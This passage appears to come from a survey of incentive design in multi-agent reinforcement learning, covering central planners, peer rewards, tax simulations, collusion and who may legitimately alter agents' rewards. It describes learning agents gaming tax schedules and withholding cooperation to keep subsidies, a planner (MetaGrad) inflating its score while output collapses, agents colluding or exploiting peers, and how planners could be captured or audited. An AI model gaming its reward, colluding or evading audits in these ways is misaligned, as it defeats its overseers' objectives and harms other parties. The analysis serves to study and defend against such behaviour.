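The number of runs matters most for claims about stability. A method that fails in 30 per cent of runs will show no failures in about 17 per cent of five-run experiments, but in less than 0.1 per cent of twenty-run experiments. Yang and colleagues used eight runs in Escape Room, ten in Cleanup and four in Gather-Trade-Build. These are enough to detect a method that nearly always fails, but not one that fails occasionally.

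Finally, experiments should vary the group size, for example two, five and twenty agents, and the spread of the harm, with one game where only neighbours can see the damage and another where it reaches everyone. If the theory is right, peers should do best in small groups with local damage, and the planner should overtake them as the damage reaches more agents. If a planner with a restricted view does better even with two agents, the reason is probably that it is easier to train.

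## Collusion and exploitation under each arrangement

A scheme that raises welfare among agents that simply follow their rewards may fail once agents try to profit from the scheme itself. Some agents may collude to gain at the expense of the others or of the scheme's purpose. A single agent may also exploit the scheme, and whoever sets the incentives may exploit everyone else.

Definitions of collusion differ in what counts as harm and who decides. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models in Cleanup and in a bluffing game, measures harm by the returns players actually receive. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) also counts harm to outside parties and lets the platform's operator define it. The second definition doesn't require secrecy or intent, since the harm is the same without them.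 Agents that drain a planner's budget may harm no other player, so a test based only on players' returns would miss them. Under the second definition, however, an operator that profits from a harm can exclude it.

### Moving income between tax years

In the AI Economist, Zheng and colleagues found that agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income. Without hiding any income, they paid less total tax than they would have on a steady income. The tactic worked under both the learned schedule and the Saez formula, because both taxed some high incomes at lower marginal rates than middle incomes. It did not appear under the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income.

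The table shows what the tactic can save on 320 coins earned over two years. It gives the total tax under a simplified schedule of 50 per cent on the first 160 coins and 20 per cent on anything above.

| | 160 coins each year | 320 coins in one year, none in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified schedule | 160 | 112 |
| US federal schedule | 65 | 87 |

Under the simplified schedule, an agent that bunches its income saves 48 coins, or 30 per cent of its tax. If four agents share the revenue equally, its own rebate falls by 12 coins, so it gains 36. The planner loses nothing, and the gain comes from the other three agents, who lose 12 coins each.

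The learned taxes still beat the Saez formula, but agents gamed the Saez taxes too, so this comparison does not show how much harm the gaming did. Resistance to gaming does not guarantee high welfare, since the federal schedule scored lower than the learned one. The learned planner had the advantage of training against agents that gamed it, so its reward already reflected the lost revenue. Zheng and colleagues distinguish gaming, which changes when an agent earns its income, from evasion, which hides income. Their agents could not evade taxes, so the simulation left out a tactic that a real tax office would face.

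Taxing each agent's average income over all the years would remove the gain from bunching. The planner would then have to keep one schedule throughout, and agents would not know their final bill until the last year. The results of Gasztowtt and colleagues suggest that keeping one schedule may have little downside. The planner could instead use only rates that never fall as income rises, but that would rule out the schedule that did best in the simulation.

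### Holding back to keep a subsidy

Baumann and colleagues' planner rewards cooperation while it is rare and stops once it is common, so agents that look far enough ahead could gain by cooperating less than they otherwise would. This resembles what economists call the ratchet effect, in which workers who show they can produce more face a higher target next time. The learners in the experiments followed the immediate gradient of their rewards, so they could not plan to hold back in this way.

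The following numbers are an illustration and not an experimental result. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, suppose a planner pays 1.1 for each cooperative act until more than 90 per cent of all acts are cooperative. It then ends the subsidy and keeps both players cooperating with the threat of a fine, which leaves each with 3 a round. While the subsidy lasts, two players that each cooperate independently with probability $p$ expect

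$1 + 2p + 1.1p = 1 + 3.1p$

At 89 per cent cooperation, each player gets about 3.76 a round, 0.76 more than if they reached the threshold. The planner pays out almost 2 a round for as long as they stay below it, and welfare stays at 5.56 instead of 6.

The players do not even need to coordinate. Suppose one player looks ahead and the other is an ordinary learner, which always cooperates because the subsidy makes cooperating worth 0.1 more than defecting. If the first player cooperates 79 per cent of the time, 89.5 per cent of all acts are cooperative and the subsidy continues. The first player then gets about 4.08, and the learner gets 3.47.

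Holding back benefits the players only if the threshold is high enough. With a subsidy of 1.1, players that cooperate with probability $p$ get $1 + 3.1p$ each, which exceeds the 3 they would get from full cooperation without a subsidy only if $p$ is above about 65 per cent. A planner that switched to fines at 50 per cent, where fines become cheaper, would leave players that held back with 2.55. A larger subsidy can make holding back worthwhile even at that threshold. At 3, the most that Baumann and colleagues allow, players that cooperate half the time get 3.5. Overpayment is a real risk, since their planner paid out an average of 3.31 a round in the prisoner's dilemma when it worked from estimates, compared with 0.77 when it had exact values.

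A revenue-neutral scheme cannot reward a symmetric pair for holding back cooperation, because its transfers sum to zero and the two players together get only the game's payoffs. If they behave alike and the rules treat them alike, each expects $1 + 2p$, where $p$ is the probability of cooperating. That is 2.78 at 89 per cent cooperation and 3 at full cooperation. However, the revenue-neutral planner did much worse in Stag Hunt. Revenue neutrality also protects the planner only if the pair funds the whole scheme. If ten agents share the cost of a subsidy equally, a pair that receives 2.2 contributes only 0.44 towards it.

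The planner could also fine defection from the start and never offer a subsidy. Two players that cooperate with probability $p$ would then each get $3.1p - 0.1$, which is highest when they always cooperate. But while they learn, the players are worse off than without a planner. If both cooperate with probability 0.25, each gets 0.675 instead of 1.5, so players free to leave might do so before learning to cooperate.

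### Agents that plan around a learning planner

Any planner that learns from agents' behaviour gives them a reason to mislead it. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) studies a principal that acts first and learns from an agent's replies without knowing the agent's payoffs. The agent knows how the principal learns, so it may choose a reply that lowers its payoff now to get better treatment later.

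Their remedy is for the principal to learn slowly. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent values the next round at $\gamma$ times the present one, and the principal does not use a reply until $D$ rounds later. A misleading reply can then gain the agent at most

$\varepsilon = \gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \dfrac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$

so the agent will not give up more than $\varepsilon$ to mislead the principal. To bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.05, the delay must be 51 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 757 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.99. The principal must still tolerate errors of up to $\varepsilon$ in each reply, which is why Haghtalab and colleagues combine the delay with learning methods that withstand small errors.

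This slows learning. In the simplest version, the principal runs $D$ copies of its learning method in turn, which can multiply its losses from learning by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues do better in some settings. For a seller learning demand over $T$ rounds, they bound the loss by roughly $\sqrt{T} + 1/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent's patience adds to the loss without multiplying it.

The same defence works against the ratchet. Suppose the planner keeps paying the subsidy for $D$ rounds after cooperation passes 90 per cent. Two players that cooperate fully get 4.1 each round for $D$ rounds and 3 afterwards, while two that hold back get 3.76 in every round. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, full cooperation is better for the pair when the delay is at least 117 rounds. The planner pays about 257 in subsidies during a 117-round delay. More patient players require a longer delay.

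*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) makes a weaker assumption about how agents learn. A no-regret learner may use any method, provided that its average payoff eventually comes close to what the best single strategy would have earned against the same play by others. A mediator watches these learners and can pay them but not fine them. The paper proves that a fixed total budget is not enough if the game lasts long enough. However, the mediator can steer players to a chosen pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, with payments that average almost zero per round.

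In Stag Hunt, for example, the mediator can promise 1.1 to a player that cooperates while the other defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and once both cooperate, the mediator pays nothing. The average payment over $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten thousand times as many rounds. The method cannot sustain cooperation with vanishing payments in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperation is not an equilibrium there and the mediator would have to keep paying.

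This guarantee also does not cover a player that holds back on cooperation to keep a subsidy. In the illustration with two players at 89 per cent, each would have earned 0.011 more a round by always cooperating, given what the other did and what the planner paid. Each player's regret therefore grows by 0.011 every round, so neither is a no-regret learner. But each earns more than a no-regret learner would, because the planner's payments depend on the players' behaviour, while regret is calculated as if they were fixed.

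Other work on steering also lacks a defence against such players. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) drops the assumption, common in earlier work, that the planner knows the agents' payoffs. The planner learns them by paying the agents and watching how they respond, but the agents must still be no-regret learners. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), the planner gets only one run, so it must discover how the agents learn while steering them. Those agents follow standard learning rules and do not choose them to influence the planner.

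A mechanism that protects against one strategic agent may also fail against two. *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents* (2022) bounds how much an agent can gain by misreporting to a central planner that learns how to allocate goods, but its proofs assume that every other agent is honest.

The pivotal mechanism, a standard method from economics, shows why this assumption matters. Suppose one agent gains 1 from an action and ten victims lose 0.05 each, or 0.5 in total, so the planner should allow it. The planner asks the victims for their losses and bans the action if the reported total exceeds 1. A victim whose report changes the decision pays the net loss that the change causes everyone else.

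If one victim falsely reports a loss of 2, the planner bans the action and charges that victim 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, far more than the 0.05 loss the victim avoids. If two victims each falsely report a loss of 2, either report alone would be enough for the ban, so neither victim pays, and the group loses 0.5. The planner could measure the harm itself instead of asking, but planners usually ask because they cannot see the harm.

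### A planner that inflates its own score

A planner can also raise its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. MetaGrad did this in Gather-Trade-Build, where the score was equality times productivity. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, which began with agents trained without taxes, the score was higher at episode 1,300 than at episode 100,000, although agents earned less before redistribution. MetaGrad had set high taxes on skilled agents, which made incomes nearly equal immediately, while output took time to respond.

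Skilled agents then had little reason to earn, and output collapsed to its lowest point near episode 8,900. MetaGrad changed its taxes, and output recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 while equality stayed about the same. The later schedule resembled the federal one, with a much lower rate between 39 and 84 coins, the bracket of most skilled agents except the very highest earners.

The delay explains the sudden peak, but the formula also allows a large fall in output. Four agents with 100, 30, 20 and 10 coins have a score of about 67. If the planner divides the same 160 coins equally, the score rises to 160. Total income could then fall by 58 per cent before the score returned to 67. A planner that maximised total income would not have this weakness, because moving coins between agents does not change the total, but it would also have no reason to reduce inequality.

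The main defence is to score a policy only after the agents have adapted to it, as Gasztowtt and colleagues did. This takes many more episodes, and in a real economy each tax schedule could need years. Zheng and colleagues found that the planner stopped improving if it started learning too early, partly because poorly trained agents distorted its reward. Their planner began to optimise tax rates only after roughly 30 million steps.

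The planner's designers could also set a minimum output, which would catch a collapse but might also reject taxes that reduce output for a worthwhile gain in equality. Freezing the planner's rule makes an inflated score more dangerous. If Yang and colleagues had frozen the taxes at episode 1,300, MetaGrad could not have repaired the damage.

### Peers that stop paying

Peer incentives let agents exploit one another without a planner. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measures this by comparing agent $i$'s return with what it would have earned among independent learners:

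$e_i = \max(0, \; G_i^{ind} - G_i^{peer})$

Here $G_i^{ind}$ is the agent's return when nobody gives rewards, and $G_i^{peer}$ is its return under the peer scheme, counting the rewards it receives and subtracting those it gives. A score above zero means the agent would have been better off without the scheme.

The exploitation score depends on how well independent learners do. In the original Escape Room, with a reward of 10 for leaving, two independent learners both ran for the door and lost 1. An agent that pulls the lever without receiving anything in return also loses 1, so its exploitation score is zero. Chelărescu therefore lowered the reward for leaving to 1.1. Independent learners then stayed where they started and got 0, so the score could detect exploitation.

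When two LIO agents played this version, one learned to leave through the door and stopped rewarding the other, which kept pulling the lever and ended below zero. Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their asymmetric Escape Room, but here both agents could give rewards, and this did not protect the lever-puller.

Chelărescu then gave each agent an extra action that rejected incoming rewards. The sender still lost what it had sent, but the recipient did not learn from it. This ended exploitation, but it also ended cooperation, because neither agent sent the other enough reward and both ended up staying at the start.

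This is weak evidence against a right to reject payments. The pair gains only 0.1 by cooperating, so the reward for pulling the lever has to fall between 1 and 1.1. A sender that is still searching for that amount loses its payment whenever the other agent rejects it. An Escape Room with a reward of 10 would allow a much wider range of fair payments.

Rejection is also hard to learn, because refusing a reward never raises an agent's present return. Its only benefit is to stop the agent from learning a habit that others will later exploit. An ordinary learner that treats rejection as one more action gets no credit for that benefit, just as the dual-RL planner got no credit for incentives that worked over many episodes. Chelărescu suggests a rejection rule that accounts for the agent's own future learning, as LIO's incentive function does for the recipient's. This would require more computation,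 and Chelărescu did not test it.

In Cleanup, the LIO agent that collected apples and rewarded the other for cleaning was exploited. It ended with a return of about −60, while the cleaner ended with about 100. Independent learners got about 5 each, so the harvester's exploitation score was about 65. The pair's total return of 40 was still four times that of independent learners, so the result would look like a success if only welfare were reported. The agents also swapped roles during training. When the harvester reduced the rewards it gave to avoid a loss, the other agent stopped cleaning.

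The right to reject rewards does not help an agent that gives too much. Agents probably give too much because of LIO's settings, which Chelărescu left at their defaults. In Cleanup, those settings barely penalize giving during training, while Chelărescu's measure deducts the full amount given. Deducting the full amount during training would discourage excessive giving, but agents might then stop giving too early.

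With contracts, an agent can refuse earlier, before the game starts, and it accepts or rejects the whole arrangement. An agent that judges contracts correctly accepts only those that leave it at least as well off as before, so its exploitation score is zero. But that is a low bar, because a contract that gives the proposer almost all of the gain also meets it.

### Payments for harm and threats

Two peers can make a deal that benefits both and harms a third. Suppose an action by agent B raises agent A's return by 2 but lowers B's by 1 and agent C's by 3. If A gives B a reward of 1.1 for taking it, A ends with 0.9, B with 0.1 and C with −3, so the group loses 2. Nothing in LIO prevents this, because an agent can reward any action that raises its own return.

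C could pay B not to harm it. A will offer B at most 2, which would leave B with 1 after the cost of acting, so C has to pay slightly more than 1. This prevents the harm, but B now profits from its ability to harm C. B may not need A's offer to do this. If B harms C once at a cost of 1, and C then learns to give B 0.5 a round to stop, B is better off after three rounds. LIO's ban on fines does not prevent this, because B makes the threat through its actions in the game.

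Threats can also affect contracts, because a proposer gains when the others expect little without one. In Chicken, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 3.5 for a lone defector, 2 for a lone cooperator and 1 for mutual defection, it is an equilibrium for A to defect and B to cooperate. If both expect this without a contract, B will accept anything above 2, so A can propose a contract that leaves it almost 4. If they instead expect A to cooperate and B to defect, B will refuse anything below 3.5, and A gets at most 2.5. A reputation for stubbornness is therefore worth up to 1.5 to A. The equilibria that Christoffersen and colleagues study exclude empty threats, but this threat is credible because defecting is A's best response when B cooperates.

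A rule against paying agents to refrain from harm would remove the profit from such threats. It would also ban useful deals, such as the one in Emergency Merge, where the ambulance pays the cars to stay behind it. To tell a threat from a fair price, the enforcer would have to know what each agent would have done without the payment. The group could instead require everyone affected by a contract to consent to it. C would then veto A's deal with B, but in a large group any agent could block a useful contract or demand payment for its consent.

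### A captured planner and a captured coalition

A captured planner serves one agent or group instead of pursuing its stated objective. Someone could capture a planner by bribing its operator, changing its objective, or feeding it false data about the economy. The damage depends on what the planner can do.

A planner can reach every agent at once. Suppose 100 agents earn 100 coins each, and a captured planner adds 1 percentage point to everyone's tax and gives the proceeds to one of them. The favoured agent gains 99 coins and would pay up to that much for the favour, while the others lose 1 coin each and would spend no more than that to stop it. Opposing the planner therefore has the same free-riding problem as paying for peer incentives.

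Peers cannot tax outsiders, so a coalition of five has to fund its payments from its members' own rewards. It can hurt others only through its members' actions in the game, such as blocking paths or taking apples. Bribing one peer changes only the incentives that peer gives. The damage therefore tends to stay near the coalition, although a coalition that pollutes a shared river can still harm everyone downstream.

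General rules limit favouritism less than they seem to. In a four-agent economy where only the best builder reaches the bracket from 204 to 510 coins, a planner could cut that bracket's rate from 35 per cent to zero without naming anyone. A builder that earns 300 coins would save about 34 coins in tax. Because tax revenue is rebated equally, each agent's rebate would fall by about 8 coins, leaving the builder about 25 coins better off and the other three about 8 coins worse off each.

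Zhang and colleagues note that a mediator with unlimited payments can steer players to any outcome, not only an equilibrium. Limiting its budget does not always help, because a mediator with almost no money can still do harm in a game with several equilibria. In Stag Hunt, it could promise to pay 1.1 to any player that defects while the other cooperates. Defecting is then better whatever the other player does, so both defect and welfare falls from 6 to 2. The mediator pays nothing because neither player cooperates.

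A planner's single rule is easier to inspect than peer incentives, where every agent may be rewarding every other. But the AI Economist's learned tax schedules have no simple explanation, which makes it hard to tell whether a tax is clever or corrupt. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and use the AI system's results to disguise this. They call for inspectable code and full transparency in any policy based on such simulations.

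An auditor could also retrain the planner and compare the new schedule with the original. Zheng and colleagues found that separate runs in the same economy produced similar schedules, with a median distance of 0.15 between them, compared with 0.57 for runs in different economies or with different objectives. A schedule that somebody had altered after training might therefore stand out. Each check would take about a billion training steps, and it would miss any manipulation of the simulator or the objective, because retraining would reproduce the effects.

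Collusion among peers gives an auditor less to compare. The payments may look like ordinary incentives, and victims may see their losses without knowing who caused them. A public record of every payment would help, but it would reduce the privacy and independence that make peer schemes attractive, and agents could still trade favours through their actions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* instead looks for signs of collusion inside the models. This would require access to the models' internal workings, which companies with competing agents have reason to refuse.

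## Who may alter rewards

A planner's powers limit both the good it can do if it is honest and the damage it can do if it is captured. Researchers usually grant authority over rewards with one line of simulator code, but outside the simulator somebody has to hold that authority, and the agents' owners must either accept it or have no way to refuse.

### What the algorithms take for granted

The MetaGrad planner sets incentives that enter every agent's reward function. Each agent learns from the resulting reward and has no action for declining the incentive. Yang and colleagues, who proposed MetaGrad in 2022, present this as a limited power compared with centralised training, where one body updates every agent's policy directly.

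The planner still has a lot of power, because such an agent pursues only its reward. Yang and colleagues write that the reward function completely represents an agent's preference and changes as the planner changes the incentives. They use this to explain why incentive compatibility generally does not apply to complex simulations, though it is a central concern in auctions, where bidders may misreport what they are willing to pay. By the same premise, the agent has no basis for consent, because if the planner determines what the agent prefers, the agent has no preference of its own by which to judge the planner.

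Changing an agent's reward signal does not compensate its owner. Suppose a company owns the lever-puller in a two-agent Escape Room and loses 1 whenever the agent pulls the lever. If the planner adds 1.1 to the agent's reward for pulling, the agent learns to pull because its net reward is now 0.1. The company also gains 0.1 if the planner pays it 1.1, but it loses 1 every episode if the planner only changes the number the agent learns from. The simulations contain no owners, so in them paying for an action and altering the training signal are the same thing.

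In LIO, the peer scheme, every agent can alter every other agent's reward, and the recipient learns from the altered reward without filtering it. Yang and colleagues (2020) describe this as adding reward channels to the environment, which they consider feasible in many settings with side payments.

When LIO agents have no direct access to one another's parameters, they must observe or estimate what the others see, do and earn, and it must be common knowledge that everyone learns by reinforcement. Yang and colleagues argue that these requirements are met wherever incentives are feasible, because no agent could rationally reward others without such observations. That seems too strong, since a harvester can reward another agent for cleaning the river without knowing what else that agent sees or earns. The harvester needs the extra information only to predict how the reward will change the cleaner's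 learning.

IQ-Flow needs less information because its planner works without access to the agents' internal parameters, but the planner still adds its own term to every agent's reward. Guresti and colleagues argue that once separately trained agents share an environment, it will be unrealistic to assume full control over their internal parameters and learning. An owner who refused to share an agent's parameters might also refuse to let an outsider change its reward.

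Yang and colleagues objected in 2022 that there may be nobody who chooses to deploy LIO agents. Their own planner, MetaGrad, faces a similar objection, because there may be nobody with the authority to run it. MetaGrad assumes only that agents learn from rewards that depend on the incentives, but this holds only if every owner connects its agent's reward to the planner.

Peer incentives and central planners differ in how many owners must agree. Peer incentives can start with one owner willing to give rewards and another willing to let its agent learn from them. A planner that reaches only willing owners may make them worse off. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Suppose owner A accepts a fine of 1.1 for defecting and owner B does not. A then cooperates, B defects, and A's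 payoff falls from 1 to 0. Neither owner should accept the planner alone, although both gain if both accept. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this problem, but the planner's authority then comes from the owners' consent.

### Fining, paying and redistributing

Authority over rewards includes several powers, and a party may hold one without the others. The prisoner's dilemma shows what each can achieve.

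A party that can fine secures cooperation at no cost, since the threat of a fine of 1.1 is enough.

Often nobody has the right to fine the agents. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011; first appeared in 2004) studies an interested party that cannot change the rules of a game, forbid any action or make the players pay. It can only promise payments that depend on what the players do, so it must be able to see their actions. The players must also believe that it will pay, and the paper describes this reliability as the party's only source of power.

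They assume very little about the players, only that nobody chooses a dominated action, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The price of an outcome is the most the party has to pay to make rational players choose it. For an outcome $z$, their Theorem 1 gives the price as

$k(z) = \sum_i (b_i - u_i)$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff in $z$, and $b_i$ is the most it could get if the others kept to $z$. The formula adds up what each player would gain by being the only one to depart from $z$. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, each player would gain 4 − 3 = 1, so the total payment is 2 per round.

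The party can achieve that price by paying each player 1 if both cooperate and promising slightly more than 1 to a player that cooperates while the other defects. Against a cooperator, cooperating and defecting then both yield 4. Against a defector, cooperating yields slightly more than 1 and defecting yields 1. Defecting is therefore dominated, both players cooperate, and the party pays 2. If it paid less for mutual cooperation, a player facing a cooperator would still do better by defecting. Learning agents need slightly more than 1 each, because an agent that follows the gradient of its reward gets no push towards cooperation from a tie.

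It follows from the theorem that an outcome requires no payment exactly when it is already an equilibrium. By the same formula, mutual cooperation requires a payment of 1 per round in Chicken, where a lone defector gets 3.5, and none in Stag Hunt. The party pays every round, so over 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma it pays 200, and the players' total extrinsic return rises from 200 to 600.

Someone who can only pay agents still has considerable power over who gets what. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which two agents each choose a fast or a slow machine. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the fast machine, each gets 3, and if both choose the slow one, each gets 2. The payer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast machine, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 then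 always does best on the fast machine and agent 2 on the slow one. The payer has therefore prevented congestion and decided which agent gets 6 and which gets 4, without paying anything.

A small budget can also lead to an unfair outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, a party with 1.5 to spend per round could afford to have A defect and B cooperate, but not to have both cooperate. The unequal outcome costs only 1, because A already prefers to defect and B needs only 1 to offset what it would gain by defecting too. With the payment, A gets 4 and B gets 1.

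A party that can only redistribute may take no more than it hands out. The table compares the three powers.

| Power | Rule | Party pays each round once both cooperate | Lone defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Take 1.1 from each defector | 0 | 2.9 |
| Promise payments | Pay each cooperator 1, or slightly more if the other defects | 2 | 4 |
| Redistribute | Move 1.1 from a lone defector to the lone cooperator | 0 | 2.9 |

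Redistribution costs as little as a fine here, but it requires the same authority to take 1.1 from a player that has not agreed to pay. It also cannot raise or lower both players' payoffs at once, which is why Baumann and colleagues found that a revenue-neutral planner often failed in Stag Hunt. Promised payments never leave a player with less than the original game would have paid for the same actions, so a party with no right to take anything can still offer them.

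### Guarding the planner

Whoever holds one of these powers may misuse it, and a second authority set up to prevent that may need watching too. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for mechanism design theory, devoted his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007), to this problem. The lecture distinguishes the legal game, in which players use only moves the rules permit, from the true game, which also includes illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds when legal moves are more attractive than illegal ones in the true game.

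Hurwicz rejects the common claim that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because no player gains by departing from it alone. The definition considers only legal departures. A player may still gain by cheating, and somebody has to make sure that the promised outcomes happen.

In most simulations of planners, agents cannot hide income, block a transfer or tamper with the planner, and the planner always does what it announced. A small change to the prisoner's dilemma shows how much these assumptions matter. If the planner catches a defector with probability $p$ and fines it $f$, the fine deters only if $pf$ exceeds 1. A fine of 1.1 works if the planner catches more than 91 per cent of defections. A planner that catches half of them needs a fine above 2, which does more harm when it falls on an innocent player by mistake.

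If guardians can be corrupt, they need guardians of their own, and so on without end. Hurwicz describes several ways out:

- Some rules enforce themselves physically, such as a device that slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.
- Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have both the ethics to obey the rules and the influence to make lower guardians obey them.
- Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, which gives even selfish officials a reason to supervise their staff.
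- Guards can watch one another in a circle. If guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2 and guard 1 watches guard 3, nobody goes unwatched.

Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials, who were not elected, ended the scheme with a sting operation. The operation helped their careers and protected them from blame, so he considers self-interest enough to explain why they acted.

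Automatic transfers in a simulator resemble the tyre-slashing device, and outside a simulator a contract written as code can come close to it. But code enforces whatever objective its author chose, so someone must still check the author. A circle of guards is more promising for planners. The agents' owners could appoint an auditor to inspect the operator, who would enforce the rules on the owners. Hurwicz's circle works only if each guard keeps the next one honest, and it would fail if the operator and the auditor colluded.

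### Letting people vote on the rule

Voters could also choose the rule itself. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a planner to design a rule that people would vote for, so the researchers did not have to decide what counts as a fair outcome.

Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player, the head, received 10 coins, and the other three, the tail, each received between 2 and 10, depending on the group. Every player chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule divided it among the players.

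Koster and colleagues compared the learned rule with three familiar ones. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. A libertarian rule returns to each player 1.6 times what that player put in. A liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their own coins that each player contributed. The table shows a round in which the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes both of its coins, which makes a fund of 17.6.

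| Rule | Head gets from the fund | Each tail player gets from the fund | Head ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A head player that contributes nothing keeps at least 10 coins, so it has a reason to hold back under two of these rules. In the experiments, head players' contributions stayed flat under the liberal egalitarian rule while the tail players learned to contribute.

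To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks on data from earlier games to imitate how people play and vote. A reinforcement learning planner then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. They tested this rule on people, added the new data and repeated the process.

In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in random order, and then its four members voted on which rule to continue with. The probability of continuing with a rule equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The learned rule won 66 per cent of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian. In the most unequal groups, where one player received at least two and a half times as much as each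 of the others, the learned rule won 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from a tie.

The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Koster and colleagues also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them £2 for each vote they won. New players preferred the learned rule to these human referees by 63 to 37 per cent.

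The votes are evidence of consent, but only to one of two rules that the researchers offered. Players could not reject both or propose a third. The comparison with the strict egalitarian rule comes closest to a vote on having a planner at all, since that rule amounts to a planner who does nothing. About a third of voters preferred the egalitarian rule.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner that maximises votes may serve a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities to its objective. In their own experiment, a version of the planner trained on simulated players who maximised their earnings paid out mainly to the three tail players and neglected the head. Human head players soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and 57 per cent of participants preferred the rule trained on human data. The head's ability to withhold coins protected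 it better than its single vote did. A minority with nothing the majority needs would lack this protection.

They also deny that their results support "AI government", in which autonomous agents make policy without human intervention. They see the method as a way to develop policies, which elected people would then put into effect. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues that also covers learned auctions and tax policies, likewise describes the aim as finding rules that are better for people.

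### Simulated governments

Voting can also cover how a planner spends its revenue. Dizaji (2024), in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, extends the AI Economist's Gather-Trade-Build economy to six agents and four building materials, and lets tax revenue pay for producing more of them. In all three systems of government the planner sets the tax rates. What differs is who decides how to invest the revenue:

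- In the libertarian system, each agent invests its own taxes according to its own ranking of the materials.
- In the mixed system, the planner combines the agents' rankings by a Borda count, which gives a material more points the higher each voter ranks it, and invests accordingly.
- In the utilitarian system, the planner chooses the ranking itself.

A Borda count can protect a minority, but voters can manipulate it. Suppose four agents rank the materials wood, stone, iron, soil, and two rank them stone, iron, soil, wood. With 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third, wood gets 12 points and stone gets 14, so stone wins although most agents put wood first. If two of the four misreport their ranking as wood, iron, soil, stone, stone falls to 10 points and wood wins.

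Dizaji reports strong evidence that the utilitarian system helps agents most in developing a shared language for building together, but calls the results tentative overall. Agents in this economy earn more once they use the same words, which may give a central decision-maker an advantage that it would lack elsewhere. According to Dizaji's summary of an earlier study, the libertarian system produced higher prosperity and lower equality. The summary is inconsistent on fairness, since Dizaji first writes that the libertarian system produced fairer agents and then reports no significant difference. None of these agents can vote on the tax rates or the planner's objective, so even under the libertarian system only the planner can tax.

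Dizaji's *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes* simulates an arbitrary ruler. The planner collects taxes as in the AI Economist but returns the money only to agents whose last income exceeded a random cutoff between 70 and 80 per cent of the average. Suppose five agents earn 100, 60, 45, 25 and 20 coins and the planner collects 60 coins in tax. Equal shares would give each agent 12 coins. Under the arbitrary rule, only the three richest receive anything, each a random amount between 12 and 28 coins.

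The effect depended on the map. Where each material lay in a separate band, incomes and tax revenue fell to zero in three of four runs, so the ruler also ended up with nothing. Where the materials were spread evenly, the economy kept going in all four runs, with higher output and lower equality. The evidence is thin because Dizaji ran each combination of settings only once. Still, the design shows that checking a planner's objective alone can miss favouritism, because this objective treated all agents alike and only the rule for returning the money favoured the rich.

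### Elected and imposed enforcers

Experiments with people show that the source of an enforcer's power can affect how well enforcement works. In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) ran a public goods game in Uganda. The players were 1,543 farmers from 50 existing producer cooperatives, according to F1000's commentary on the study, *Legitimate authority?* (2011).

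A single monitor, chosen at random in some groups and elected in others, could sanction players. Players responded more to the authority of an elected monitor. Baldassarri and Grossman attribute this to legitimacy, which they say some people derive from their position in a social hierarchy. The farmers who played were already familiar with belonging to an organisation with leaders, so the result may not extend to strangers or to a software planner, which has no standing in a community before the vote.

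People may also create a central enforcer without an election. In an experiment reported in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Peer punishment failed to overcome free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when players could make these transfers. Cooperators who did not want to punish gave their power to others who would punish on the group's behalf. This suggests that a planner could emerge from peer incentives without any prior authority, although this relies on cooperators being present.

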